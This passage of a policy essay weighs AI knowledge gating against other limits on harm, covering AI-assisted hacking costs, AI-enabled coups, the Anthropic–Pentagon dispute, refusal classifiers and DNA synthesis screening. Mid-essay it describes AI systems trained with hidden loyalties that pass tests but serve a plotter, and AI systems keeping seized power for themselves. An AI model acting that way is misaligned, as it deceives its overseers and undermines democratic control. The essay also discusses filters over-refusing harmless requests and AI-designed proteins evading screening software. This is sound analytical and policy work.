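| $100 | 47% | 4.7 |
| $1,000 | 63% | 0.63 |

Spending a hundred times as much on a target only about doubles the chance of success. A criminal who doesn't care whom they rob therefore needs little capital, while someone who wants one particular well-defended target needs a lot. Real targets vary more than this, and no budget will be enough against some of them.

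The table also shows that if computing became ten times cheaper, $10 would buy the 47% chance that now costs $100. Prices are hard to compare over time because the models keep changing. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* discusses an estimate of $12,500 for a 100-million-token attempt with Mythos Preview, and explains that this was a ceiling because the estimate charged every token at the highest rate. AISI later reported about $85 for a run of the same length with a model from Anthropic's less expensive Opus 4 series. Most of that gap comes from the choice of model and the method of counting, so it is weak evidence of how fast prices are falling.

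The same money buys more each year. IT Pro's *AI is getting better at security* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of computer security tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the length grows nearly sixfold in a year, and two models released since the estimate were well above the trend. Open models trail the leading ones by six months to a year, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI cited in Zhang (2026), *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. An attacker who can't afford or get access to the best model may be able to wait for a cheaper one.

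Zhang's scheme for describing attackers rates their money separately from their knowledge, organisation and equipment, so it can be used to judge who could pay for a project like the HAWK one. At $100,000, that project falls in the "moderate" band, from $50,000 to $1 million, where Zhang places a hypothetical gang of five criminals. Of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000. If the project's price fell tenfold, to $10,000, many more groups could afford it. Such groups are also currently hindered by Anthropic's restrictions on access to its Mythos models.

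Some attackers avoid the cost of AI by stealing access to it. Programs connect to an AI service with a key, a secret code that tells the company whom to bill. Anthropic reports that criminals steal these keys from its customers, resell them and use them to run their own attacks, so the victim pays and may also be blamed. The activist in its September report worked for a month using only stolen keys. As a form of capital, computing is therefore much easier to steal than enriched uranium, which a thief would have to carry away.

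### What still holds attackers back

An agent can't exploit a flaw that somebody has already fixed. The NCSC said that standard good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, and that the agents' activity was noisy and easy to detect, though future tools may be quieter. But organisations have to act on this advice, which is harder with twice as many flaws. Abdullahi (2026) argues in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that security teams should therefore decide what to fix first based on what attackers are exploiting, which of their systems are exposed and how much damage a failure would do to the business.

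Attackers can also steal data long before anyone detects them. Zhang cites figures from the security company Mandiant showing that intruders in 2025 went unnoticed for a median of 14 days. In one of Anthropic's cases, the attacker got from first access to large-scale theft within hours.

Defenders can use AI too, and Amodei thinks there is at least some hope that defence could keep up with attack. This is one reason he worries less about computer attacks than about biological ones. The other is that computer attacks are much less likely to kill people. But the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) warns that defenders cannot use AI in the same way attackers can, and one of the NCSC's technology chiefs expects AI to help attackers more in the short term. Part of the reason is probably that an attacker loses little when an agent fails nine times out of ten, while a hospital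 can't let a defensive agent shut down the wrong system even once.

Criminals who break into a system must then turn their access into money. Hughes and colleagues describe the boring work of administration, customer management and cashing out as a key barrier to growth for many criminal businesses. Stolen files are worth money only if a buyer wants them or the victim will pay to keep them private, and criminals still need launderers to handle the proceeds of extortion. One criminal in Anthropic's report demanded between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for a set of stolen data, but the demand doesn't show that anyone paid. If agents let many more gangs steal data, buyers will have more to choose from and prices may well fall.

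The prospect of arrest is harder to assess, because nobody can count the people it deters. Arrests do happen. In November 2026 the news site that carries Martin's reports covered the extradition from Italy of a Kazakh suspected of hacking for ransom, and a guilty plea in Britain by a teenager who had leaked footage of an unreleased video game. AI replaces accomplices who might talk to the police, but the company that provides it may keep records and pass them on, as Anthropic says it did where appropriate. Criminals who use AI can also still be careless. One in Anthropic's report, who ran a large automated operation, left details of their own systems exposed. But the apparent skill of an attack no longer tells investigators much about who is behind it.

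These limits don't apply equally to everyone. The activist wanted information about political opponents and didn't need to sell it. A state's spies don't need to sell what they steal either, and they have little to fear from the police of the country they attack.

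## Seizing and abusing institutional power

Sceptics count the need for institutional power among the obstacles to harm because an ordinary person has no soldiers, officials or legal authority. This obstacle protects the public from outsiders, but not from a president, a general or the head of a large company, who already has institutional power. Their need for others to cooperate has usually limited what such people can do.

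### Why rulers need other people

The philosopher David Hume pointed out in 1741 that force is always on the side of the governed, because there are more of them. A Roman emperor could force unarmed subjects to obey, but he still had to win over his guards. Rulers need people to carry weapons, sign warrants and keep files, and any of those people may refuse.

In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister, interior minister and head of the KGB tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. They formally commanded nearly all the armed force in the country. But the special forces they had counted on would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

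A plot that needs many people is also hard to keep secret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person who learns of an illegal plan has a 1% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. A plan that needs 20 people stays secret about 82% of the time, while one that needs 500 stays secret less than 1% of the time.

Open disobedience works differently, because an army can still function when a few members refuse orders. Soldiers watch one another, and those who expect a coup to fail have good reason to stay out of it. Because their decisions depend on one another, a ruler who seems secure can lose control quickly once enough people stop obeying.

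Autocracies' need for human cooperation often fails to restrain them, since many people have carried out terrible orders. Amodei claims only that autocracies need people to do their work, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they will be. An autocracy that used AI for the same work would not face those limits.

### The argument about AI-enabled coups

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) develops this worry into an argument about people who use AI to take power, not AI systems that take power for themselves. Filan (2025) explains this distinction when introducing an interview with Davidson in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. The argument's premise is that AI will eventually do most of the work that soldiers, analysts and officials do now.

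With good enough AI, a head of state or military commander could replace staff with systems that obey only them. Unlike human soldiers, who may also be loyal to their comrades, the constitution, or relatives who may be among the protesters, these systems would have no competing loyalties. The leader would no longer need the consent of the people they replaced, much as a scam gang would no longer need captive workers. The replacement could also begin as a way to save money, years before anyone thought of abusing it.

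Openly demanding personal obedience from every system would alarm people, so Davidson and colleagues also consider hidden loyalties. A developer might train an AI system to pass its tests and serve its official owner, but act for someone else at a decisive moment. A plotter would have to recruit a thousand disloyal officials one at a time, and any of them might reveal the plot. But if a thousand offices used copies of one model, a hidden loyalty in that model would be present in every copy.

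Finally, the people who run a leading AI project, or the officials who oversee it, might be able to use its best systems while everyone else had much weaker ones. They would then get better help with strategy, persuasion, weapons design and cyberattacks than the legislators, judges and journalists who are supposed to keep watch on them. They could use this advantage to gain influence gradually, with no obvious moment for others to resist.

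Davidson and colleagues conclude that a very small group, or even one person, could seize power this way, including in an established democracy. This conclusion depends heavily on the premise, which is least secure for physical force. No government has an army of robots that could hold a capital city, so soldiers can still refuse to take part for now.

Much repression is office work, however, and AI is closer to replacing the people who do that. Amodei gives the example of recording every conversation in public places, which the US constitution would probably allow. Until now, nobody could have hired enough people to listen to the recordings, but an AI system could transcribe them all and work out the loyalties of most citizens.

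Copies of a model behave alike, which could also help defenders. In a group of a thousand officials, some will usually obey an illegal order, but if a model reliably refuses such orders, a thousand copies of it would all refuse. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to set and enforce rules against this kind of misuse, check their systems for hidden loyalties, and share the strongest systems among several parties.

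Plotters might also have reason to fear the AI systems they use. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argues that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust AI systems to take power, and couldn't easily use people to control those systems at the same time. If the systems had aims of their own, they might keep the power for themselves. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but it would make a reckless one's attempt even more dangerous for everyone else.

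### Two meanings of misuse

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that the word "misuse" covers two dangers that need different remedies. Weak actors, such as terrorists, could gain a new ability to cause destruction, and people who are already powerful could gain far more control over everyone else. When AI companies talk about preventing misuse, they mostly don't mean the second danger.

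Knowledge gating addresses the first danger. A refusal may stop a stranger using a chatbot, but it does little against the head of the company that controls the refusals, or against a government that takes over the system. Protecting the model from theft doesn't help much either, because these people have permission to use it. Shlegeris puts more hope in transparency, so that a small conspiracy can't use powerful systems in secret, and in controls on company insiders. He also complains that developers describe their work against terrorists as if it dealt with misuse in general.

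One reply to Shlegeris defends refusals. If a company's model won't help even its chief executive with something outrageous, the executive needs a version without refusals, and the company can require several people to approve access to it. This seems right, but much abuse of power looks like ordinary administration, such as watching dissidents a little more closely, and neither refusals nor insider controls are likely to prevent that.

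Amodei thinks people should worry "likely substantially more" about the use of AI to seize or wield power than about its use by individuals and small groups for destruction. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, including his own. Anthropic sells to the American government and competes with Chinese developers, so this ranking deserves some caution. Amodei bases it on which actors combine access to AI with existing political power or a record of repression.

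Sceptics who think that capital and power are the real limits should find that reasoning hard to resist. In the production function with r = −1, knowledge is worth most to those who have plenty of everything else:

| Everything other than knowledge | Output when knowledge is 1 | Output when knowledge is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.98 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 100 |

The same increase in knowledge roughly doubles the output of the actor with few other resources, but multiplies the output of the better-resourced actor about fiftyfold. If a chatbot is nearly useless to a lone criminal because they lack money and standing, it could be very useful to an organisation that has both.

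The table exaggerates what expertise alone would do for a government, because governments already employ experts and don't start with so little knowledge. But AI may give them labour that doesn't refuse orders. This adds directly to their institutional power by removing the need for human cooperation that used to limit it.

### Authority, slow adoption and rivals

Narayanan and Kapoor take a more reassuring view because they distinguish capability from power. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their prediction that control will be "primarily in the hands of people and organizations", with more and more jobs consisting of supervising AI. dkalish explains in *Existential and/or Normal Technology* that people who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a more capable system will also be more powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this inference and look for safety in institutions, incentives and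 regulation. The Carnegie Endowment's summary of an interview with Kapoor gives his view that even capable systems depend on human and institutional choices for their power in the world.

The need for knowledge, capital and power is a good answer to the fear that a clever AI system, or someone without power who has one, could simply take charge. An excellent plan for running a ministry doesn't give anyone the authority to run it. This is a weaker answer to Davidson and colleagues, because the plotters they describe already have authority. Humans could keep control of AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, with that control concentrated in very few people. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also relies on institutions to keep AI in check, and a coup is an attack on those institutions.

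Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to adopt AI slowly. In slides hosted by the World Bank, Narayanan describes a "big gap between models and products". He gives the example of the bar exam, which AI can pass, although lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. Slow adoption matters here because officials and soldiers can keep refusing to cooperate for as long as their employers need them. Amodei, writing about jobs, accepts that some organisations will take years to adopt AI but says the delay will "merely buy us time".

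The American armed forces were using AI tools in the 2026 conflict with Iran but said that people made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. This is some evidence that AI had entered military work quickly without yet replacing the people whose refusal to take part in an abuse of power would matter most.

Another objection is that everyone else will have AI too. Courts, opposition parties, journalists and rival states could use it to uncover a plot or defend themselves. Amodei replies that such defences will work only if the defenders' AI is about as powerful as the attacker's. That may be hard to maintain, because each generation of AI helps to build the next and a leader could pull further ahead. Even if several states were evenly matched, each could still repress its own population, who would have no comparable AI.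 The objection is therefore strong only to the extent that the public has access to the best AI systems.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

When AI systems do work that people used to do, the companies that supply those systems may be able to refuse in place of those people. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, tested how much such a refusal can achieve.

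The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The terms allowed many uses, including offensive computer operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or directly see how the Department was using its models.

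In the autumn of 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told the company that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he said, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions.

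Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The government argues that elected leaders and the officers under them, not a private company, should decide how the armed forces operate within the law. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) writes for the America First Policy Institute that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But if the armed forces depend on a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses, they can't be sure what its product will do in an operation. Fox News quotes a Pentagon spokesman as saying that the Department wanted neither mass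 surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, nor weapons that work without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's limits would have prevented nothing the Department planned to do, but would have given a company a say in military decisions.

Anthropic agreed that military decisions belonged to the Department, and it offered to help replace Claude if the Department preferred another supplier. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, which would make a promise to stay within the law a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

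On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin accepted that the Department could choose its own suppliers, but found no legal basis for the much wider penalties.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the majority's reasoning. That law covers the risk that someone will manipulate a product to deny its function, and the majority held that the motive doesn't matter. Anthropic has no remote switch, but its training shapes how each new version of Claude behaves, and the Department can't keep using an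 old version indefinitely. The majority also found that the Department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress aimed the law at subversive and deceptive acts, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, takes a similar view in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), warning that a law against malicious foreign espionage could become a way to coerce suppliers.

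The ruling may not last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

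The dispute shows how weak a supplier's refusal can be. Anthropic could withhold only its own models, while Hegseth could turn to other companies and punish Anthropic for refusing. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Other suppliers may well decide not to ask for limits at all. None of this was a coup, and the public record doesn't show that the Department intended either of the uses Anthropic ruled out.

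Davidson and colleagues advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single developer could control the state through hidden loyalties. This is sensible, but it also makes it easier for a government to replace any supplier that objects, which could weaken such refusals further. A sole supplier's refusal would be much more effective, but it would give an unelected company a veto over an elected government. This is one version of the objection that knowledge gating concentrates power.

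Limits set by a legislature would apply to every supplier and would come from elected representatives. Amodei supports such legislation to protect civil liberties, and perhaps even a constitutional amendment. The law would still need officials willing to obey it and to report colleagues who did not. As a government replaces more of those officials with AI, the law's effect will depend more on whom the AI obeys.

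## Restricting knowledge or restricting materials, money and services

Companies and officials can set limits at more points when the possible wrongdoer is a stranger rather than a government. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) divides a misuse of AI into stages, called the Misuse Chain. First, someone acquires the capabilities they need, which include chemicals or social media accounts as well as AI. Then they act, the harm spreads, and afterwards the authorities respond. Knowledge gating and controls on materials both belong to the first stage, so the sceptics' complaint is that knowledge gating limits the wrong capability.

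### Refusals, classifiers and verified access

The simplest way to restrict knowledge is to train the model to refuse requests for it. Anthropic, for example, absolutely prohibits Claude from doing a few things, including helping with biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. Amodei accepts that people can get past any model's training, so since mid-2025 Anthropic has also used classifiers, separate programs that detect and block answers related to biological weapons. Amodei describes them as highly robust, though Anthropic has an interest in that judgement.

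Classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models. At that rate, a company with a computing bill of $1 billion would spend nearly $50 million on them. Amodei worries about a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company can save money by dropping its classifiers while everyone shares the added risk. Some other developers also use classifiers, but when Amodei wrote, nothing required a company to keep them.

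Filters also hurt users when they block harmless requests. In 2023, Anderljung and Hazell found that OpenAI's image generator would not draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. In biology, blocking harmless requests can hold up research. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, report that some models freely give out high-risk information while others refuse ordinary science. They wrote 542 test questions, sorted by who should get an answer, to help developers set more precise limits.

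| Subject of the questions | Number | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow topics that could contribute to a catastrophe | 249 | Nobody in general use; specially vetted biosecurity testers |
| Research with both medical uses and notable potential for misuse | 149 | Verified researchers |
| Ordinary biology, and harmless questions about risky subjects | 144 | Everyone |

The middle row depends on verified access, where a company checks who a customer is before removing some of the limits. Anderljung and Hazell suggest checking names against lists of known scammers, potential terrorists and organisations under US trade restrictions. A company that hosts its own model can also look for suspicious patterns across many conversations, then investigate the customer or close the account.

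Verified access spares legitimate scientists much of the inconvenience, but it favours people with institutional power. A lone beginner will probably fail the check, while a scientist in a state laboratory may pass it easily. That scientist could also do more with the answers, if knowledge is worth most to those who already have everything else. Identity checks therefore need to be followed by some monitoring of what customers do.

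### Models that nobody can recall

These measures work only while the developer controls the model. For this reason, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* calls access control the most consequential layer of protection. Developers of open models publish the weights, the numbers that make a model work, so they can no longer monitor its use or enforce refusals. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data helps somewhat, but researchers have partly restored the missing abilities in models trained this way.

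Many specialised biological models are already open. The review cites a survey of 1,107 AI tools for biology from 76 countries. The survey examined 57 leading tools in detail and found that 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open. It found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and its accessibility, which suggests that developers seldom weigh the danger when deciding whether to make a tool open. Most of these tools process biological sequences rather than sentences, so they cannot infer a user's intent or refuse a request as a chatbot can.

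Epoch AI estimates that open models trail the leading ones by six months to a year, which gives a rough idea of how long knowledge gating lasts for general chatbots. If the gap holds, open models will match the best models of December 2026 between June and December 2027. Knowledge gating on the leading models therefore mainly delays access to the knowledge. The delay is worthwhile if governments use it to improve other controls, but less so if they treat the models' refusals as a solution.

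### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists often buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Screening these orders means checking the requested sequence for known dangers and checking that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, from the Institute for Progress, calls synthetic DNA the "highest-leverage chokepoint in the biological threat chain" because almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen relies on it. A shortage of capital offers much less protection than it once did. According to the institute, scientists spent $300,000 in 2002 making the genetic code of the poliovirus from scratch, and the materials would now cost less than $1,000.

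That experiment alarmed people enough to start the first screening efforts. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a series of reactive steps by companies and the government. Several firms formed a consortium in 2009 to develop voluntary safeguards. Amodei cites an MIT test in which 36 of 38 providers filled an order that screening should have caught.

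On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter DNA screening policy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation that campaigns for screening, explains it in detail in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Scientists with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole institution.

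The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not cover private buyers, so a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. A future administration could also revise the policy, and NIST's part depends on funding. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford, who calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but says it is uncertain whether NIST will get the money.

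Only Congress can extend the requirement to everyone. A bill from senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, would cover every company selling to American customers and add audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. A House bill, H.R. 10197, was introduced on 31 August and is still with the Energy and Commerce Committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026). Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and NTI wants the sponsors to combine the best of the House and Senate texts early in the new session. California is considering its own law, but The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* warns that a patchwork of state rules would be hard to administer.

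Support for a general screening requirement is unusually broad. In June 2026 the heads of the major AI companies joined AI sceptics, biologists and former White House officials in signing an open letter, which GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reprints. The signatories call the evidence on present-day threats from AI "genuinely mixed", but see a real possibility that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons will erode. This is a reason to strengthen controls on materials before those barriers fail. AI companies have a further reason to support the requirement, since most of the cost would fall on another industry.

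Rules in other countries matter too, because DNA is easy to ship. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have parallel efforts under way. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would adopt them to keep their American customers.

Even campaigners for supplier screening expect it to have gaps. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. The funder wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. Up to a fifth of suppliers could still lack full screening, so another target is to keep would-be wrongdoers uncertain about which suppliers those are.

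### Checks on customers and payments

Controls on materials can continue after the first sale. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* summarises the American health department's guidance, which recommends that suppliers and customers verify every later recipient of a dangerous sequence and record each transfer. An investigator could then use those records to trace the material after a mistake, whereas a chatbot company can't trace an answer once a user has passed it on.

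Governments control chemicals in much the same way as fissile material. Anderljung and Hazell point out that export controls linked to the Chemical Weapons Convention mostly restrict the chemicals and their ingredients, rather than information about their toxicity or how to make them. They would also like custom chemical manufacturers to screen requests and cooperate with the police. Companies that rent out computing power already seem to check some customers against American trade restrictions, and could extend those checks to other people likely to misuse their services.

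Such checks take labour. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who supports the new DNA policy, expects it to give institutions' biosafety officers an enormous amount of extra work. A small laboratory may find that harder to manage than a large company would.

Payment controls can make firms that handle money responsible for some of the losses. Under the US Fair Credit Billing Act, a cardholder can challenge unauthorised charges above $50. Anderljung and Hazell note that this gives financial institutions a reason to invest in security. The rule on bank transfers that Florêncio and Herley studied works on the same principle, but it doesn't cover victims whom a scammer persuades to send money, so banks have less reason to prevent those losses. Making banks liable for these losses too would give them more reason to prevent them, but banks would probably also delay more legitimate payments.

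The campaign against spam-advertised goods suggests that payment controls work best when they cover every bank a seller might use. They do little against someone who collects no proceeds, such as a spy or a political activist. A terrorist plot that costs less than $50,000 may not involve any payment large enough to stand out.

### The trade-off between misuse and use

Nearly every attempt to stop misuse also gets in the way of legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, and suggest judging it with two ratios:

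Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught by mistake) × (effect on a misuse ÷ effect on a use)

Multiplying them gives the harm that a measure prevents divided by the legitimate value it destroys. A result above 1 favours the measure, before counting the cost of running it. (In their text, Anderljung and Hazell also define targetedness the other way up, but only the formula gives this result.)

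Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot gets a million legitimate biology questions a year, worth $5 each, and ten from people planning harm. A filter blocks 90% of the harmful questions and 1% of the legitimate ones. Each legitimate question it blocks costs the researcher $2.50, because they can find the answer elsewhere with some trouble. The filter therefore costs legitimate users $25,000 a year. How much harm it prevents depends on how dangerous the plans are and how much the people behind them need the answers.

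| Expected harm of each plan | Cut in harm when the filter blocks the question | Harm prevented | Harm prevented ÷ value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 20% | $1.8 million | 72 |
| $1 million | 0.1% | $9,000 | 0.36 |
| $1 billion | 0.1% | $9 million | 360 |

The second row uses 1a3orn's hypothetical, in which knowledge accounts for only 0.1% of the difficulty, and assumes that the filter reduces expected harm by the same percentage. The filter then does more damage than good. The third row keeps the 0.1% but makes the possible harm a thousand times greater, and the filter is easily worthwhile. To reject the filter in that case, a sceptic would have to show that blocking the answer has practically no effect on the most dangerous plans, or that the filter blocks far more honest work than the example assumes.

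The formula is only as accurate as its inputs, and nobody knows how many people are planning a biological attack or how much a refusal hinders them. It also leaves out some wider effects unless somebody adds them to the values. For example, blocking misuse can make a service more useful to everyone else. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that people would encounter 300 times as many spam emails if companies had not invested in stopping them.

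Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to intervene later in the chain, when more is known about what somebody is doing. A question about the best way to break into a network could come from a criminal or from the person whose job is to protect it. They think limits on capabilities are justified when later measures are not effective enough, the potential harm is high, and the limits can target the misuse without blocking much else.

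Biological weapons meet the first two conditions, since an outbreak can spread before a vaccine exists. Whether they meet the third depends on how precisely a classifier can pick out the narrow topics at the top of Marshall and colleagues' list. Fraud mostly fails the third condition. Anderljung and Hazell observe that a personalised scam email can look just like marketing, and the filters in the romance-baiting study missed all the invented conversations. Computer attacks are a mixed case because defenders need many of the same answers as attackers, so verified access makes more sense than a general refusal.

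One example Anderljung and Hazell give is an AI model for discovering drugs, which researchers showed could also propose toxic molecules. They want developers to control access to such models, even if some people get round the controls, because fewer people would be able to cause harm. But they also accept the weak form of the sceptics' claim, since they think that limits outside AI, such as screening orders for chemicals, "likely play an even more important role".

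### Howard's objection

Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, objects that controlling access could make society less safe. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) was responding to a proposal for safety standards and possible licences for the most capable models. He argues that because such models are general-purpose tools, nobody can guarantee that they will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A government that insists on a guarantee must therefore keep the public away from the model itself and let them use only a restricted service.

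The people inside the company would still have the full version. If AI becomes extremely powerful, Howard expects everyone who cares about money or power to try to get it too. They could take senior jobs at the company, use bribery or theft, or train their own model, which Howard then estimated would cost around $100 million. The rich and the unscrupulous could end up controlling society's most powerful technology. Everyone else would have lost the means to defend themselves, including the many independent experts who might have spotted a threat that one company missed.

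Howard prefers to regulate harmful uses and to protect sensitive places such as chemical laboratories. If a benchtop DNA printer could produce a dangerous pathogen, securing all those printers would be a big job, but much smaller and less invasive than restricting the world's computers. On this point Howard agrees with the sceptics who want to control materials instead of knowledge.

The objection is strongest against broad restrictions. A company that hides a model's general abilities from the public while using them itself gains a large advantage, and Davidson and colleagues' argument about coups depends on that kind of advantage. Refusing to answer a narrow set of questions about pandemic weapons creates a much smaller one, because hardly anybody needs those answers to run a business, check on a government or defend a computer network. So a person can consistently support the refusal and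 oppose licences that only a few large companies could get.

Defence also differs by field. When many people look for flaws in software, they can fix what they find, which supports Howard's case for openness. Amodei expects less from defence in biology, because a disease spreads by itself while detection, vaccination and treatment require organising large numbers of people quickly. Giving everyone the same AI doesn't remove the delay in organising them. Legal liability, which Howard favours, is weak protection against an attacker who doesn't expect to survive.

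One compromise is to give qualified defenders early access to the strongest models. This keeps some outside experts involved, but somebody has to decide who qualifies, and independent critics may find it harder to get approved than established institutions do. Howard's worry about concentrated power applies to that decision too.

Openness may also spread power less evenly than Howard hopes. Anyone can download an open model, but few people can pay to run thousands of copies. By the sceptics' reasoning, capital would then become the limit, and a large company or government would still have a considerable advantage. Outsiders could at least examine and adapt the model, which they can't do through a restricted service.

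### Whether other limits make knowledge gating unnecessary

The sceptics conclude that nobody needs to restrict knowledge, because other things limit harmful projects. This follows only if those limits work and AI doesn't help people get past them.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 people set out to do the same serious harm. Each needs both AI advice and an order from a supplier, and would succeed with both. Knowledge gating stops 60% of them, and screening by the supplier independently stops some share of the rest.

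| Share that screening stops | Successes with screening alone | Successes with both | Harm that only knowledge gating prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| 80% | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| 50% | 500 | 200 | 300 |

With perfect screening, knowledge gating achieves nothing, as the sceptics say. As screening gets worse, the same refusals prevent more harm. If AI advice helped people get past the supplier, lowering the share stopped from 95% to 80%, the table shows that knowledge gating would prevent 120 successes instead of 30. The number rises because gating would keep people from the advice that weakened the screening.

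The first condition holds fairly well for nuclear weapons, because inspectors and police guard fissile material and advice alone can't produce it. It doesn't yet hold for biology, at least in the United States, where screening remains voluntary for private buyers and the new requirement for federally funded buyers is still coming into force.

The second condition is also doubtful in biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes research in which AI protein design tools produced variants that screening software did not reliably detect. The researchers disclosed the weakness responsibly, and revised software detected far more of the variants. So the material barrier depends partly on updating screening software as AI improves.

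AI developers can help suppliers with this. Google DeepMind has built a trial version of a watermark for AI-designed proteins, which NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* presents as a way to give suppliers more confidence in what they ship. The mark doesn't stop the protein from working. But a watermark can identify only designs from models that add one, so open models pose the same problem for watermarks as they do for refusals.

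Sceptics can fairly say that governments should fix weak screening before AI restrictions inconvenience everyone who asks a chatbot about biology. But a company can update a classifier long before Congress passes a law, and can relax it later if the other controls improve.

### Layers or physical chokepoints

Those who favour layers of controls think every control will probably fail sometimes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* assigns each control to whoever is best placed to run it. Developers control the training data and refusals, cloud companies control who can run a model, DNA suppliers check orders, and laboratories require a person to approve dangerous steps. Public health agencies look for outbreaks in case all the other controls have failed.

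Combining safeguards multiplies their protection only if they fail for different reasons. Two controls that each stop 90% of attempts would together let through 1% if they were independent, but up to 10% if the same people got past both. Verified access to AI and checks on DNA customers both rely heavily on credentials, so a malicious scientist with a respectable employer could pass both. A safeguard that doesn't depend on a person's credentials, such as reviewing the work itself or preparing hospitals for an outbreak, would add more protection than checking the same credentials again.

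The case for relying on physical chokepoints is that they work however somebody got the knowledge. A DNA supplier can stop an order without knowing whether the customer learned from an open model, a textbook or a doctorate, so money spent on screening would still be useful if every chatbot company dropped its refusals. Screening also affects only people who order DNA, and the signatories of the open letter describe it as one of the least disruptive biosecurity measures available.

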